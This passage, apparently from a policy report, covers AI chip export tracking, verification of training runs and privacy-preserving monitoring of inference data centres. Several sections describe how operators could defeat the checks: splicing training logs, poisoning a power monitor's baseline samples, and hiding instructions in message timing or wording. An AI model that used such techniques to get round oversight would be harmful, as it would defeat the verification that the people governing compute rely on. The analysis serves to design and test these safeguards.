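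The requirement has also become weaker. The March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to enforce it "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version ties it to whatever Commerce recommends in its own report to Congress. Commerce could also waive the rules altogether, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. A government that wanted to sell more chips could technically comply with this law by carrying out a few audits.

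The government record of chips survived every revision of the bill, and Commerce's power to collect information for it grew. The May 2025 version would have let Commerce demand information only from companies with an export licence. The June 2026 version extended this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. The sponsors softened the rules on the technology that critics call a back door, but their expansion of information collection attracted much less attention. The record would reveal more than any single ping because it would link each chip to a named user. In export law, "user" normally means the company that receives the chip, not the people who rent time on it or talk to a chatbot.

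The June text does not direct Commerce to apply these rules to chips inside the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. So it wouldn't create the domestic register that Plan A needs, and it doesn't cover gaming cards. It also directs Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad.

### The industry's objections

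The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. According to Transformer, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a review of technical feasibility before any law. Others argued that 180 days was unrealistic because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. Another objection was that foreign buyers might turn to Huawei if they thought American chips were being used to spy on them, and Washington would then lose the influence it was trying to protect.

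The sponsors accepted much of this. They doubled the deadline, dropped any need for new hardware, allowed audits and ordered a feasibility study. The Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" are fair, as nobody has run such a system across millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat. "Infeasible" is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires its own location software abroad.

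The objection about foreign buyers is stronger, because a mandatory check would give them more definite grounds for suspicion than China had with the H20. Still, Huawei's chips were far behind Nvidia's when Transformer examined the question, and buyers will probably prefer a much better chip to one without location checks. The objection will become more persuasive as Chinese chips improve.

### The defence bill of December 2026

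In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

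The defence bill that a senior House Republican released on December 8 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that some of the bill's language comes from the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking rules have a good chance of becoming law unless negotiators remove them. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would cover customers whom a location check can't detect.

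Bill Foster, the Democratic co-sponsor who once wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, has not given up on the idea. He told MIT Technology Review in November that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect to a network. Blocking unlicensed chips in this way comes close to the kill switch that the Chip Security Act's sponsors were careful to disclaim.

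## Checking training runs without seeing the code or data

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether it is training a model that a treaty forbids. To find that out, an inspector needs evidence about the computation, which involves the developer's code, methods and data. The data may include private conversations, since some companies train on what their users type. Some researchers would accept this kind of inspection only if the inspector learns nothing except whether the developer is complying with a rule.

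The rule can be quite detailed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives examples such as a limit on total training compute, a rule about code for cyber-attacks in the training data, and a ceiling on the finished model's test scores. The design covers only large runs on data-centre chips. Shavit writes that policing people's own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

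A developer can prove that it carried out a permitted training run by showing how it did so, but to prove that it never carried out a forbidden one, it has to account for nearly everything its chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two checks. In one, inspectors check that the developer has described its declared work truthfully and that this work follows the rules. In the other, they check that its chips did no large amount of undeclared work.

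### Fingerprints of a model in training

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Repeating a run with the same code, data and settings produces nearly the same weights. Shavit's scheme uses a copy of some of the weights as a fingerprint, because it is good evidence of which run a chip took part in.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. It turns the copy into a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the copy and from which nobody can work out the weights. The firmware stores the hash on the chip, and the developer keeps the copy.
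2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer says which run it came from and hands over hashes of that run's transcript.
5. The developer loads the real transcript into a small data centre that both sides trust. Programs there confirm that it matches the hashes, repeat some of the training and test whether the run broke a rule. Only the results leave the building.

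The copies have to be made at random times. If the developer knew when the next one was due, it could swap in the weights of an innocent model just beforehand.

Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year. By Shavit's figures, that is enough for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 calculations, slightly above the threshold in China's draft export rules. Each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. A chip picked at random has a 4 per cent chance of having taken part. If it did, it has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one fingerprint in the past 30 days. Inspecting one random chip therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence, and 60 such inspections spread over the year would have a 90 per cent chance of finding some.

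Small runs are much harder to catch. Ten H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in a year. Inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips out of 100,000 to catch that run.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 calculations worldwide, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. That estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Plan A projects about nine times that much compute in 2029, which would raise the number of inspectors needed to roughly 2,200 unless regulators looked only for larger runs.

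The scheme also makes developers store records of small experiments that no rule covers. A fingerprint doesn't show how long the run behind it lasted, so developers need a transcript of every run on every chip that inspectors might pick.

### Certificates and sealed enclosures

Shavit's chips record only an occasional fingerprint. Attestation could provide a fuller record of a chip's work. Baker and colleagues describe certificates, signed by the chip, showing that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. To stop a developer from hiding a certificate, the chip could keep a running count of those it has issued, which can't be lowered. An inspector who received 499 certificates from a chip that had issued 500 would know that one was missing.

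All this depends on software that the chip's owner can't replace, despite having the chip. Such protections have a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

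Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, move the checking to a separate processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chips. This processor monitors the data passing in and out of the chips and compares it with what the developer has declared. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several ways to do the checking. The processor could log every operation for people to audit, which would suit only developers who don't mind sharing the details. It could scan ordinary workloads and try to classify them as compliant or not. Or the developer could declare each operation, and the processor would verify these claims and use them to build a map of the whole computation.

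A verified map of this kind could be used to check many facts about a training run without leaving the enclosure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a FlexHEG design could count the calculations in a run, match the training data to hashes, or confirm that the chips had not performed certain operations. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components for the checking processor so that outsiders can audit it.

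A sealed enclosure can also block any computation that breaks a rule, and early FlexHEG proposals emphasised this. Whoever sets the rules would then have a power close to remote halting. The design is "flexible" because the rules can change after installation, so a device installed to cap training compute could later enforce something else. Supporters suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as a licence with several signatures. A device that only reports a verdict doesn't need the power to block anything, so people who accept monitoring only if it reports nothing but a verdict could reasonably insist on leaving that power out.

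### A data centre that both sides trust

A person, or at least a machine, still has to examine the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and operate the computers, so that it can trust the results. The developer's side would control the space around them to protect its secrets, searching people as they left, blocking radio signals and limiting how much data went out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the countries in a deal would build and secure together.

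Inspectors might want to keep some of their tests secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare its model to pass. The developer would then be letting an unknown program examine its most valuable files. Its main protection would be to limit the program's output to "pass" or "fail", which is too little information to leak a model.

The trusted data centre can be small because it repeats only a sample of the work. A program starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer must commit to the whole log before it knows which segments the program will check. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for confirming that a researcher's training run really took place, shows one way to do this. The researcher puts a hash of each batch of checkpoints on a public ledger. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's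 next block, then determines which segments the researcher keeps. The researcher deletes the rest, which leaves less for a thief to steal and saves a lot of storage, because one checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

### What a sample can catch

If inspectors re-run a random fraction q of the logged segments, and n segments contain a violation that a re-run would expose, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − q) to the power n. For example, if they re-run 0.1 per cent of segments and the violation spans 5,000, the chance of missing it is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. In a log of a million segments, this means re-running about 1,000, even though only one segment in 200 contains the violation.

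| Segments a re-run would expose | Chance of escape if inspectors re-run 0.1% | Chance of escape if inspectors re-run 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that shorter segments improve the odds of catching a violation for the same amount of re-running. If the developer saved checkpoints twice as often, the same violation would span 10,000 segments and its chance of escaping detection would fall to 0.005 per cent, but the developer would have twice as many checkpoints to store.

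The calculation assumes that re-running a bad segment will always expose it. But a developer could, for example, join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Every segment except the one at the join would then re-run correctly, and a 0.1 per cent sample would miss that one 999 times in 1,000. To catch such joins, Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment in ways that need little computing power, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

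A developer could also submit "training" code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data. A re-run would reproduce the false record perfectly, however many segments the inspectors chose, so a program would have to examine the code and data as well. Inspectors could also require the developer to use a random data order, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it. Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but say that researchers have tested them only in limited experiments. A random order also cannot be set in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

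Honest developers can also fail a re-run, because the same procedure gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. *OVIG* (2026), another system for checking training by repeating parts of it, allows for these differences. The checking program has to tolerate enough variation that honest developers pass, but not so much that dishonest ones can cheat.

Jin and colleagues built a working prototype, AFTUNE, that divides a run by the model's layers as well as by time, so that each block fits into the protected memory of an ordinary processor. The processor repeats the chosen blocks and returns only the result. In tests on several open models, the team reported that AFTUNE added little overhead to training and that checking took modest resources. However, AFTUNE is meant for customers who want to know whether a cloud company did the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model)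 they paid for. These customers supply the data and settings. Inspectors would know neither in advance, and they might face a government willing to spend heavily to deceive them.

### Work that is missing from the log

The most important assumption is that the log is complete. If a developer trains a forbidden model without logging it, inspectors won't find it even if they re-run every segment in the log.

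One remedy is to compare the work in the log with the work the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. This is difficult because the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work can range from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. If inspectors can't account for even 5 per cent of the capacity of a company's 100,000 H100s, the gap is equivalent to 5,000 chips, more than the secret run in the earlier example needed.

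Electricity use gives some independent evidence, but a power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). The operator also controls clock speeds and other settings that change how much power a calculation takes. Re-running a sample confirms that the work took place, so the two methods work much better together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, which uses network taps to record hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre.

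*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the simpler question of whether a sensor can detect when a chip is doing something its operator hasn't declared. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it was serving a model. A program learned the patterns of those activities and flagged everything else. Kimpson then hid bursts of training, five seconds to four minutes long, among the declared work. The program caught all 188 bursts, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

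In two other tests from 2026, which Kimpson cites, researchers taught programs to recognise training directly. Gargiulo and Kulp identified it from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from the chips' own sensors. When the operator mixed a light form of fine-tuning with other work, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent in the first test and to 43 per cent in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98 per cent by adding another check. Kimpson did not try this disguise.

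Kimpson's result is impressive, but it comes from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters. China's draft export rules concern models about 12,000 times as large. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The test produced one in 8.8 hours, which is too little data for a reliable rate, but if every chip had that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

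The method is also easy to sabotage if the operator can interfere with the first recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. This minute and a half of training made the program miss the best-hidden run completely, and the inspector got no warning that the monitor had stopped working. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with hidden training of their own.

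### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted data centre. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without learning the secret inputs. A developer could prove that its code and data had produced a model with a certain hash, and a rival government could check the proof on its own computers.

The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. Jin and colleagues report that the best systems for proving a finished model's output need thousands of times as much computing as the calculation itself. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof can add 15 minutes to generating a single token (a word or part of one). One system, VeriLoRA, can prove training, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that changes a small portion of the weights.

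If a zero-knowledge proof of a full training run took 1,000 times as much computation as the run itself, a developer that had trained a model for 100 days would need 274 years to prove it on the same chips. Proving a random 0.1 per cent of the work would take 100 days, while re-running that share would take less than two and a half hours. Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs for this reason. They also wouldn't solve the problem of the log, because a proof that one calculation took place doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

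### How close the methods are to use

Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas a new function inside the chip would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. But they acknowledge that many questions remain about how difficult, slow and expensive installing network devices at scale would be.

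Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that developers could evade the technical methods until research has made substantial progress, and they give no date for that. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret, though automation may reduce the number of people needed. Interviews also fit poorly with the verdict-only condition, because an engineer can reveal far more than whether a training run is compliant. The report would limit them to a narrow set of agreed questions.

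The two reports broadly agree, but they share an author, Miles Brundage, so they are not fully independent. Both also rest on analysis rather than a working system. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated methods for proving how a model was trained as needing research and development.

Little money has been spent on that research. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million for FlexHEG in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced for hardware mechanisms in 2025. That makes Plan A's timetable of one to two years even harder to believe. Its estimate of several billion dollars for the first generation of equipment also looks optimistic, unless the equipment can be added to existing chips. If the chips had to be replaced for security, the cost could exceed $100 billion.

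### What still gets out

Even a system that worked perfectly would give inspectors more than a yes-or-no answer on compliance. They would know how many chips a developer had and which ones they had examined. To choose which segments to check, they would need to know how many the log contained, which would give them a rough idea of the run's length. Shavit's design also allows a chip to send each fingerprint to an outside server as soon as it makes one, which would show the server's owner when the chip was active.

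Power readings are more revealing. A program that can distinguish training from inference by a chip's current can show a competitor when a company has started training its next big model. Inspectors could reduce this leak by analysing the readings inside a sealed device that releases only alarms.

Inspectors could also piece together details of a run from repeated verdicts. An inspector who could ask "Did this run use more than X calculations?" as often as they liked, changing X each time, could narrow the total to about a millionth of the original range with 20 questions. The two sides would have to agree in advance on the number and kind of questions inspectors could ask.

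A verdict of "not compliant" would lead to further disclosure. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with ambiguous evidence could ask for an explanation, start a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks or ask for a temporary pause. An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared, which could be a harmless software change. Frequent false alarms would therefore gradually erode the privacy the system is meant to protect.

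Plan A would deliberately give up much of this privacy, because its planners want training centres to publish their methods so that rivals can catch up. If the research succeeds, a treaty could use verdict-only methods to check training without that disclosure. A government that preferred to protect its companies' secrets could ask for verdict-only checks, but it would probably have to wait longer for a deal.

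### Chips outside the system

None of these methods can check a chip that the inspectors don't know about, so they are of little use without a reliable register of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China are equivalent to 660,000 H100s. By Shavit's figures, all of them running together at full speed could complete a training run of 1.3 × 10^28 calculations in about 230 days. That is a hundred times the size of the secret run in the earlier example. It is an upper limit, because real training is much less efficient and the smuggled chips have many different owners.

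Shavit's scheme would also miss some registered chips. Many older ones lack the security features it needs. Shavit would also exempt some chips at first, because inspectors had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Small fine-tuning jobs would fall below any practical threshold, although they can make an existing model more dangerous. Once a developer has trained a forbidden model, anyone with its weights can copy them without leaving a trace on the chips that trained it.

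Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that a treaty would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The critic who answered Mowshowitz in 2023 expected monitoring to become more invasive for the same reason. A verdict-only system would limit what inspectors learned at each site, but they would have to monitor many more sites.

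## Keeping conversations private in monitored data centres

Most of what inspectors might see when they check training belongs to a company. Personal privacy is harder to protect when they check inference, because the data are people's own words. A prompt may describe a symptom, a debt or a plan to leave a husband, and people who use AI agents also give them access to their emails and files. A large training run has one owner, who can negotiate with inspectors over what they see, whereas a popular chatbot may handle a billion conversations a day for people who have never heard of the inspection.

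A treaty that limits training also has to cover inference, because a developer could say that 50,000 of its chips were answering customers and secretly train a model on them. To rule this out, inspectors need evidence that the declared model produced the answers leaving the data centre, but they don't need to know what the answers were about. A government that wants to stop people getting help with a bioweapon does need to know that, so checks for misuse threaten privacy more than checks for secret training.

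### What a network tap copies

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The simplest kind is an optical splitter, which diverts 5 or 10 per cent of the light in a fibre and lets the rest continue. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026) examines whether such devices could check a data centre whose operator and inspectors distrust each other.

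Taps could go in several places. The few fibres that leave the building carry users' prompts, the model's answers and the engineers' commands. Taps on the cables to the storage machines would show which models and datasets the chips load. The cables between chips carry the intermediate results of the calculation.

The check would work like this:

1. The operator declares which models, code and data its chips are using.
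2. A tap copies each message, notes the time and turns the contents into a hash.
3. The tap signs the hash and sends it to the inspectors' log, along with the message's headers, which contain addressing information. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the inspectors pick entries from the log. They enter the hashes into a secure group of computers, and the operator enters the matching messages.
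5. Programs there confirm that the messages match the hashes, repeat some of the work and report whether it fits the declaration.

The operator can put its own splitter on the tap's outgoing cable and see every bit that the inspectors receive. It has the original messages, so it can calculate the hashes itself and would notice if the tap sent anything else.

A user's phone encrypts a conversation with a chatbot, but the encryption usually ends at one of the provider's outer servers, before the traffic reaches the data centre. According to Cankaya, the text is therefore often readable when it arrives. An operator that encrypts traffic within its own network normally has the keys and can give them to the secure computers after a session ends. Confidential computing is the exception, because it hides the keys even from the operator.

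### What taps would cost and what could defeat them

Taps on a data centre's outside connections would add almost nothing to its cost. A unit of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot sends out less than one gigabit a second, which a cheap network card can handle. Cankaya calculates that even with 100 times the expected traffic, the tapping hardware for 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on Colossus.

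Taps inside the building would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's total cost, or about $19 million to $140 million for Colossus. The chips exchange far too much data to store, so inspectors would put a splitter on every link between groups of chips but record only a random sample, perhaps 0.01 per cent of the traffic. A small sample can still be good evidence, because the numbers in one fragment are practically unique to the calculation that produced them. But the operator couldn't keep all the originals or always reproduce them exactly, so these taps might have to store the sampled numbers instead of hashes of them. Someone who had the model could probably recover some of the words in a conversation from those numbers.

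Cankaya calls for a working prototype and lists several unsolved problems. A splitter weakens the light, and some links can tolerate little loss. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, which a splitter can't tap. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into a single pod, so a whole training run could take place inside one pod without sending data through a tap placed between pods. Nobody has shown that manufacturers could make enough secure taps quickly.

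The most important unknown is how much hidden communication could get past the outside taps. An operator could hide instructions in the timing of messages or in the wording of an answer. Cankaya estimates that about 100 bits a second might get through, but nobody has tested the estimate on real traffic. At that rate, smuggling out a large model would take centuries, but an operator could still send about one megabyte a day, which is enough to give instructions to a secret job.

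Good taps would also leave part of the problem unsolved. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* offers its hashes only as raw evidence and does not address whether the declared work is allowed.

### Whether governments would get readable text

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is right that plaintext would often reach the taps. But in Cankaya's design, the plaintext passes only briefly through the tap's circuits, and the inspectors receive only hashes and headers. So taps don't have to give governments readable text, but the same splitter would work just as well with a device that sent them everything.

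The planners have not clearly enough ruled out using the taps to make users' conversations public. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the taps are meant to spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. Its example is the code that trains AIs, which can be published without publishing conversations. However, the fibres leaving a building can carry engineers' commands and users' prompts together, so a treaty would have to specify exactly which messages the taps may reveal.

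Even the hashes and headers reveal some information. Headers can show which machines exchanged a message and when, and a log of message sizes can hint at the subject. Anyone who suspects that a message contained certain words can hash those words and check the log for a match. This works only on short, predictable messages, and the operator could prevent it by adding random characters to each one. But the inspectors would want some control over those characters, because they are a good place to hide instructions.

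The bigger worry is still that the user's own government could demand the readable text the operator has to keep for the check. Storing that text costs too little for anyone to delete it to save money. At the rates Cankaya uses, all the answers from 200,000 GPUs, stored as text, would take up only about 100 terabytes a day, which fits on five large hard drives.

### Re-running conversations that nobody has kept

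Some business customers already have zero data retention, under a promise set out in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's developer documentation mentions exceptions in rare cases involving images and files, and some features store data even for these customers.

An operator that kept this promise fully would fail the check described above. Inspectors would produce the hash of an earlier message, and the operator would no longer have the message to match it. Re-running an answer means loading the declared model, giving it the same prompt and settings, and comparing the new answer with the recorded one. This is impossible without the prompt, which is probably why Plan A limits zero data retention.

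But inspectors need only a tiny sample. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and 0.5 per cent of them are fakes used to hide other work. If inspectors re-ran one conversation in a million, they would check 1,000 a day and have a 99.3 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. A user who had 3,000 conversations a year would have only a 0.3 per cent chance that any of them was re-run. Privacy suffers more from the operator having to keep every conversation, because it can't know which ones the inspectors will choose.

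The operator would not have to keep conversations for long. It could encrypt each one with a separate key, wait an hour for inspectors to choose a random sample, and then destroy the keys to the rest, much as SciCheck lets researchers delete unneeded records of a training run. Keeping conversations for an hour instead of a month is much better for privacy, but inspectors who received a tip later could not go back and check. The operator could also have copied the keys, and nobody can prove that it hasn't.

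Designers usually limit how much data the secure computers can send out to prevent the theft of a model. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. But the same connection could carry almost two million words of text a day, which might be enough for every conversation in the inspectors' sample. A limit that protects the company's model could therefore still let its users' conversations leak. Sending out only a single "pass" or "fail" for the whole sample would be much safer.

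Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the text of conversations off the inspectors' computers entirely, and proving only a sample of answers would limit the extra computing. If a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the answer itself, proving one answer in a million would add only 1 per cent to the operator's work. The operator would still have to keep every prompt until the sample was drawn. Proofs for the largest models are still a long way off, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats the method as a fallback in case it matures.

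Slower cables between groups of chips might let inspectors do without users' prompts. During training, these groups repeatedly send one another large updates to the model, whereas a chatbot mostly sends out text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on bandwidth separated the two kinds of work. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, for example, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. Inspectors would only have to check that the limit was in place. This is the best of these methods for privacy, but researchers are developing ways to train with much less communication, and inspectors could not detect misuse from the speed of a cable.

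### Classifiers that release only flagged cases

AI companies have run into the same conflict while trying to detect misuse. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Neither conversation looks alarming on its own, so a system that doesn't retain the first may miss the attack.

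Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. It later softened the rule for companies with zero-retention policies, which would be able to keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

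In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. An automatic system looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal. The text stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. According to Axios, the system covers businesses and developers but not people on consumer ChatGPT plans. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* says OpenAI planned to publish a technical paper in September.

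This arrangement could protect customers from curious OpenAI employees, but it wouldn't satisfy a treaty inspector, who has to consider that the operator and the customer might be working together. For example, a secret laboratory posing as a customer would control its own keys.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and at this scale even rare ones affect many people. Suppose a classifier examines a billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If it catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would flag 950 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones each day. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

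| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous | Chance that a harmless user is flagged in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.01% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.09% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 9% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the user has 3,000 conversations a year and that errors fall at random. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, "only flagged cases" would include at least one conversation from nearly every such user. The same user's risk from the random re-runs described earlier was 0.3 per cent. Real errors would fall unevenly, and nurses, crime novelists and security researchers would get far more than their share.

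A second classifier could check whatever the first one flagged. If its errors were as rare as the first one's and independent of them, it would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because both classifiers are likely to wrongly flag a novelist's question about poison.

Inspectors could instead count the alarms without opening any conversations. This would be much more private, but a secret project that ran five million jobs over a year would add only about 13,000 alarms a day to the usual million. A change in how people used the chatbot could easily hide this 1.3 per cent increase.

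Someone must also decide what to do about a real alarm. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how about a dozen OpenAI employees read what a user had written about gun violence and debated whether to report the user. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. Reading the user's messages didn't prevent the attack.

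### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep a conversation private from the company that runs the computer. The chip encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests an attestation of which software is running there. If the attestation shows the expected software, the device encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected area can use. The model generates its response inside that area, and the response is encrypted before it leaves.

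A tap would then record only encrypted data. When the chip alone manages the keys, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them after the session. Cankaya acknowledges that this conflicts with verification and discusses several ways around it. The operator could leave traffic on the tapped cables unencrypted, but users would lose the hardware's protection against a dishonest operator. An active tap in the middle of the connection could decrypt the traffic, but this would be more complicated. The checking program could also run inside the protected area and release only a verdict. That would be the best option for users, but each government would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and China is unlikely to trust Nvidia.

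The conflict is limited for now because most advanced AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks. Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt the links between their AI chips. Nvidia is moving towards encrypting everything, though Cankaya expects that it won't be able to do so without a large slowdown until its Rubin generation at the earliest. If customers start demanding confidential computing, a treaty that relies on taps will become harder to enforce each year.

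Cankaya also argues that taps can protect users, because they would record an operator's attempt to copy customers' data out of the building. This would help against a thief or a dishonest company, but less so if the operator's own government had ordered the copying, because foreign inspectors looking for secret training might have no right to object.

Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. A data centre's operator always has physical access, so confidential computing is weakest against the party that users and inspectors most need to guard against. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests extending attestation to a whole data centre and adding security cameras that outsiders can check for tampering. The cameras would make a physical attack harder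 to hide.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and proposes a building with one-way data links, fixed software and very restricted access. RAND says engineers could build it today with proven technology, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A company that updates its chatbot every week could hardly work under the building's restrictions.

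### Private services already in use

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services on confidential computing, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta says its Private Processing can summarise a user's unread WhatsApp messages without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. These services show that companies can run useful AI for very large numbers of people without keeping readable records of their conversations.

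Outsiders can check Apple's service more thoroughly than they can check an ordinary promise to delete data. Apple publishes the software its servers run and records each version in a public log. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Researchers can examine the published software for functions that store or forward prompts, though Apple has released the source code for only some of it.

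Users can't check the chips in the same way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that private AI clouds don't offer the guarantees of end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the outside companies that relay the traffic and the systems that monitor for abuse. The monitoring matters most for a treaty, because a monitoring program inside the protected area has to read the conversation. Attestation can show that the program is the published one, but someone still has to judge whether it releases too much.

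### What hardware can enforce and what rests on trust

A chip can withhold a key from any program that isn't on an approved list. A one-way link can stop a checking computer from sending text back, and a splitter lets the operator confirm that a tap sends only hashes. These protections don't depend on anyone's good intentions, as long as nobody has tampered with the equipment.

Zero data retention is harder to enforce, because no measurement can show that no copy exists elsewhere. Hardware can help if the prompt is readable only inside a protected area whose published software deletes it. Once an ordinary server has handled the text, customers have to rely on the operator's promise to delete it. An auditor can test whether the operator keeps that promise but can't prove it. Most business customers with zero data retention today depend on a contract.

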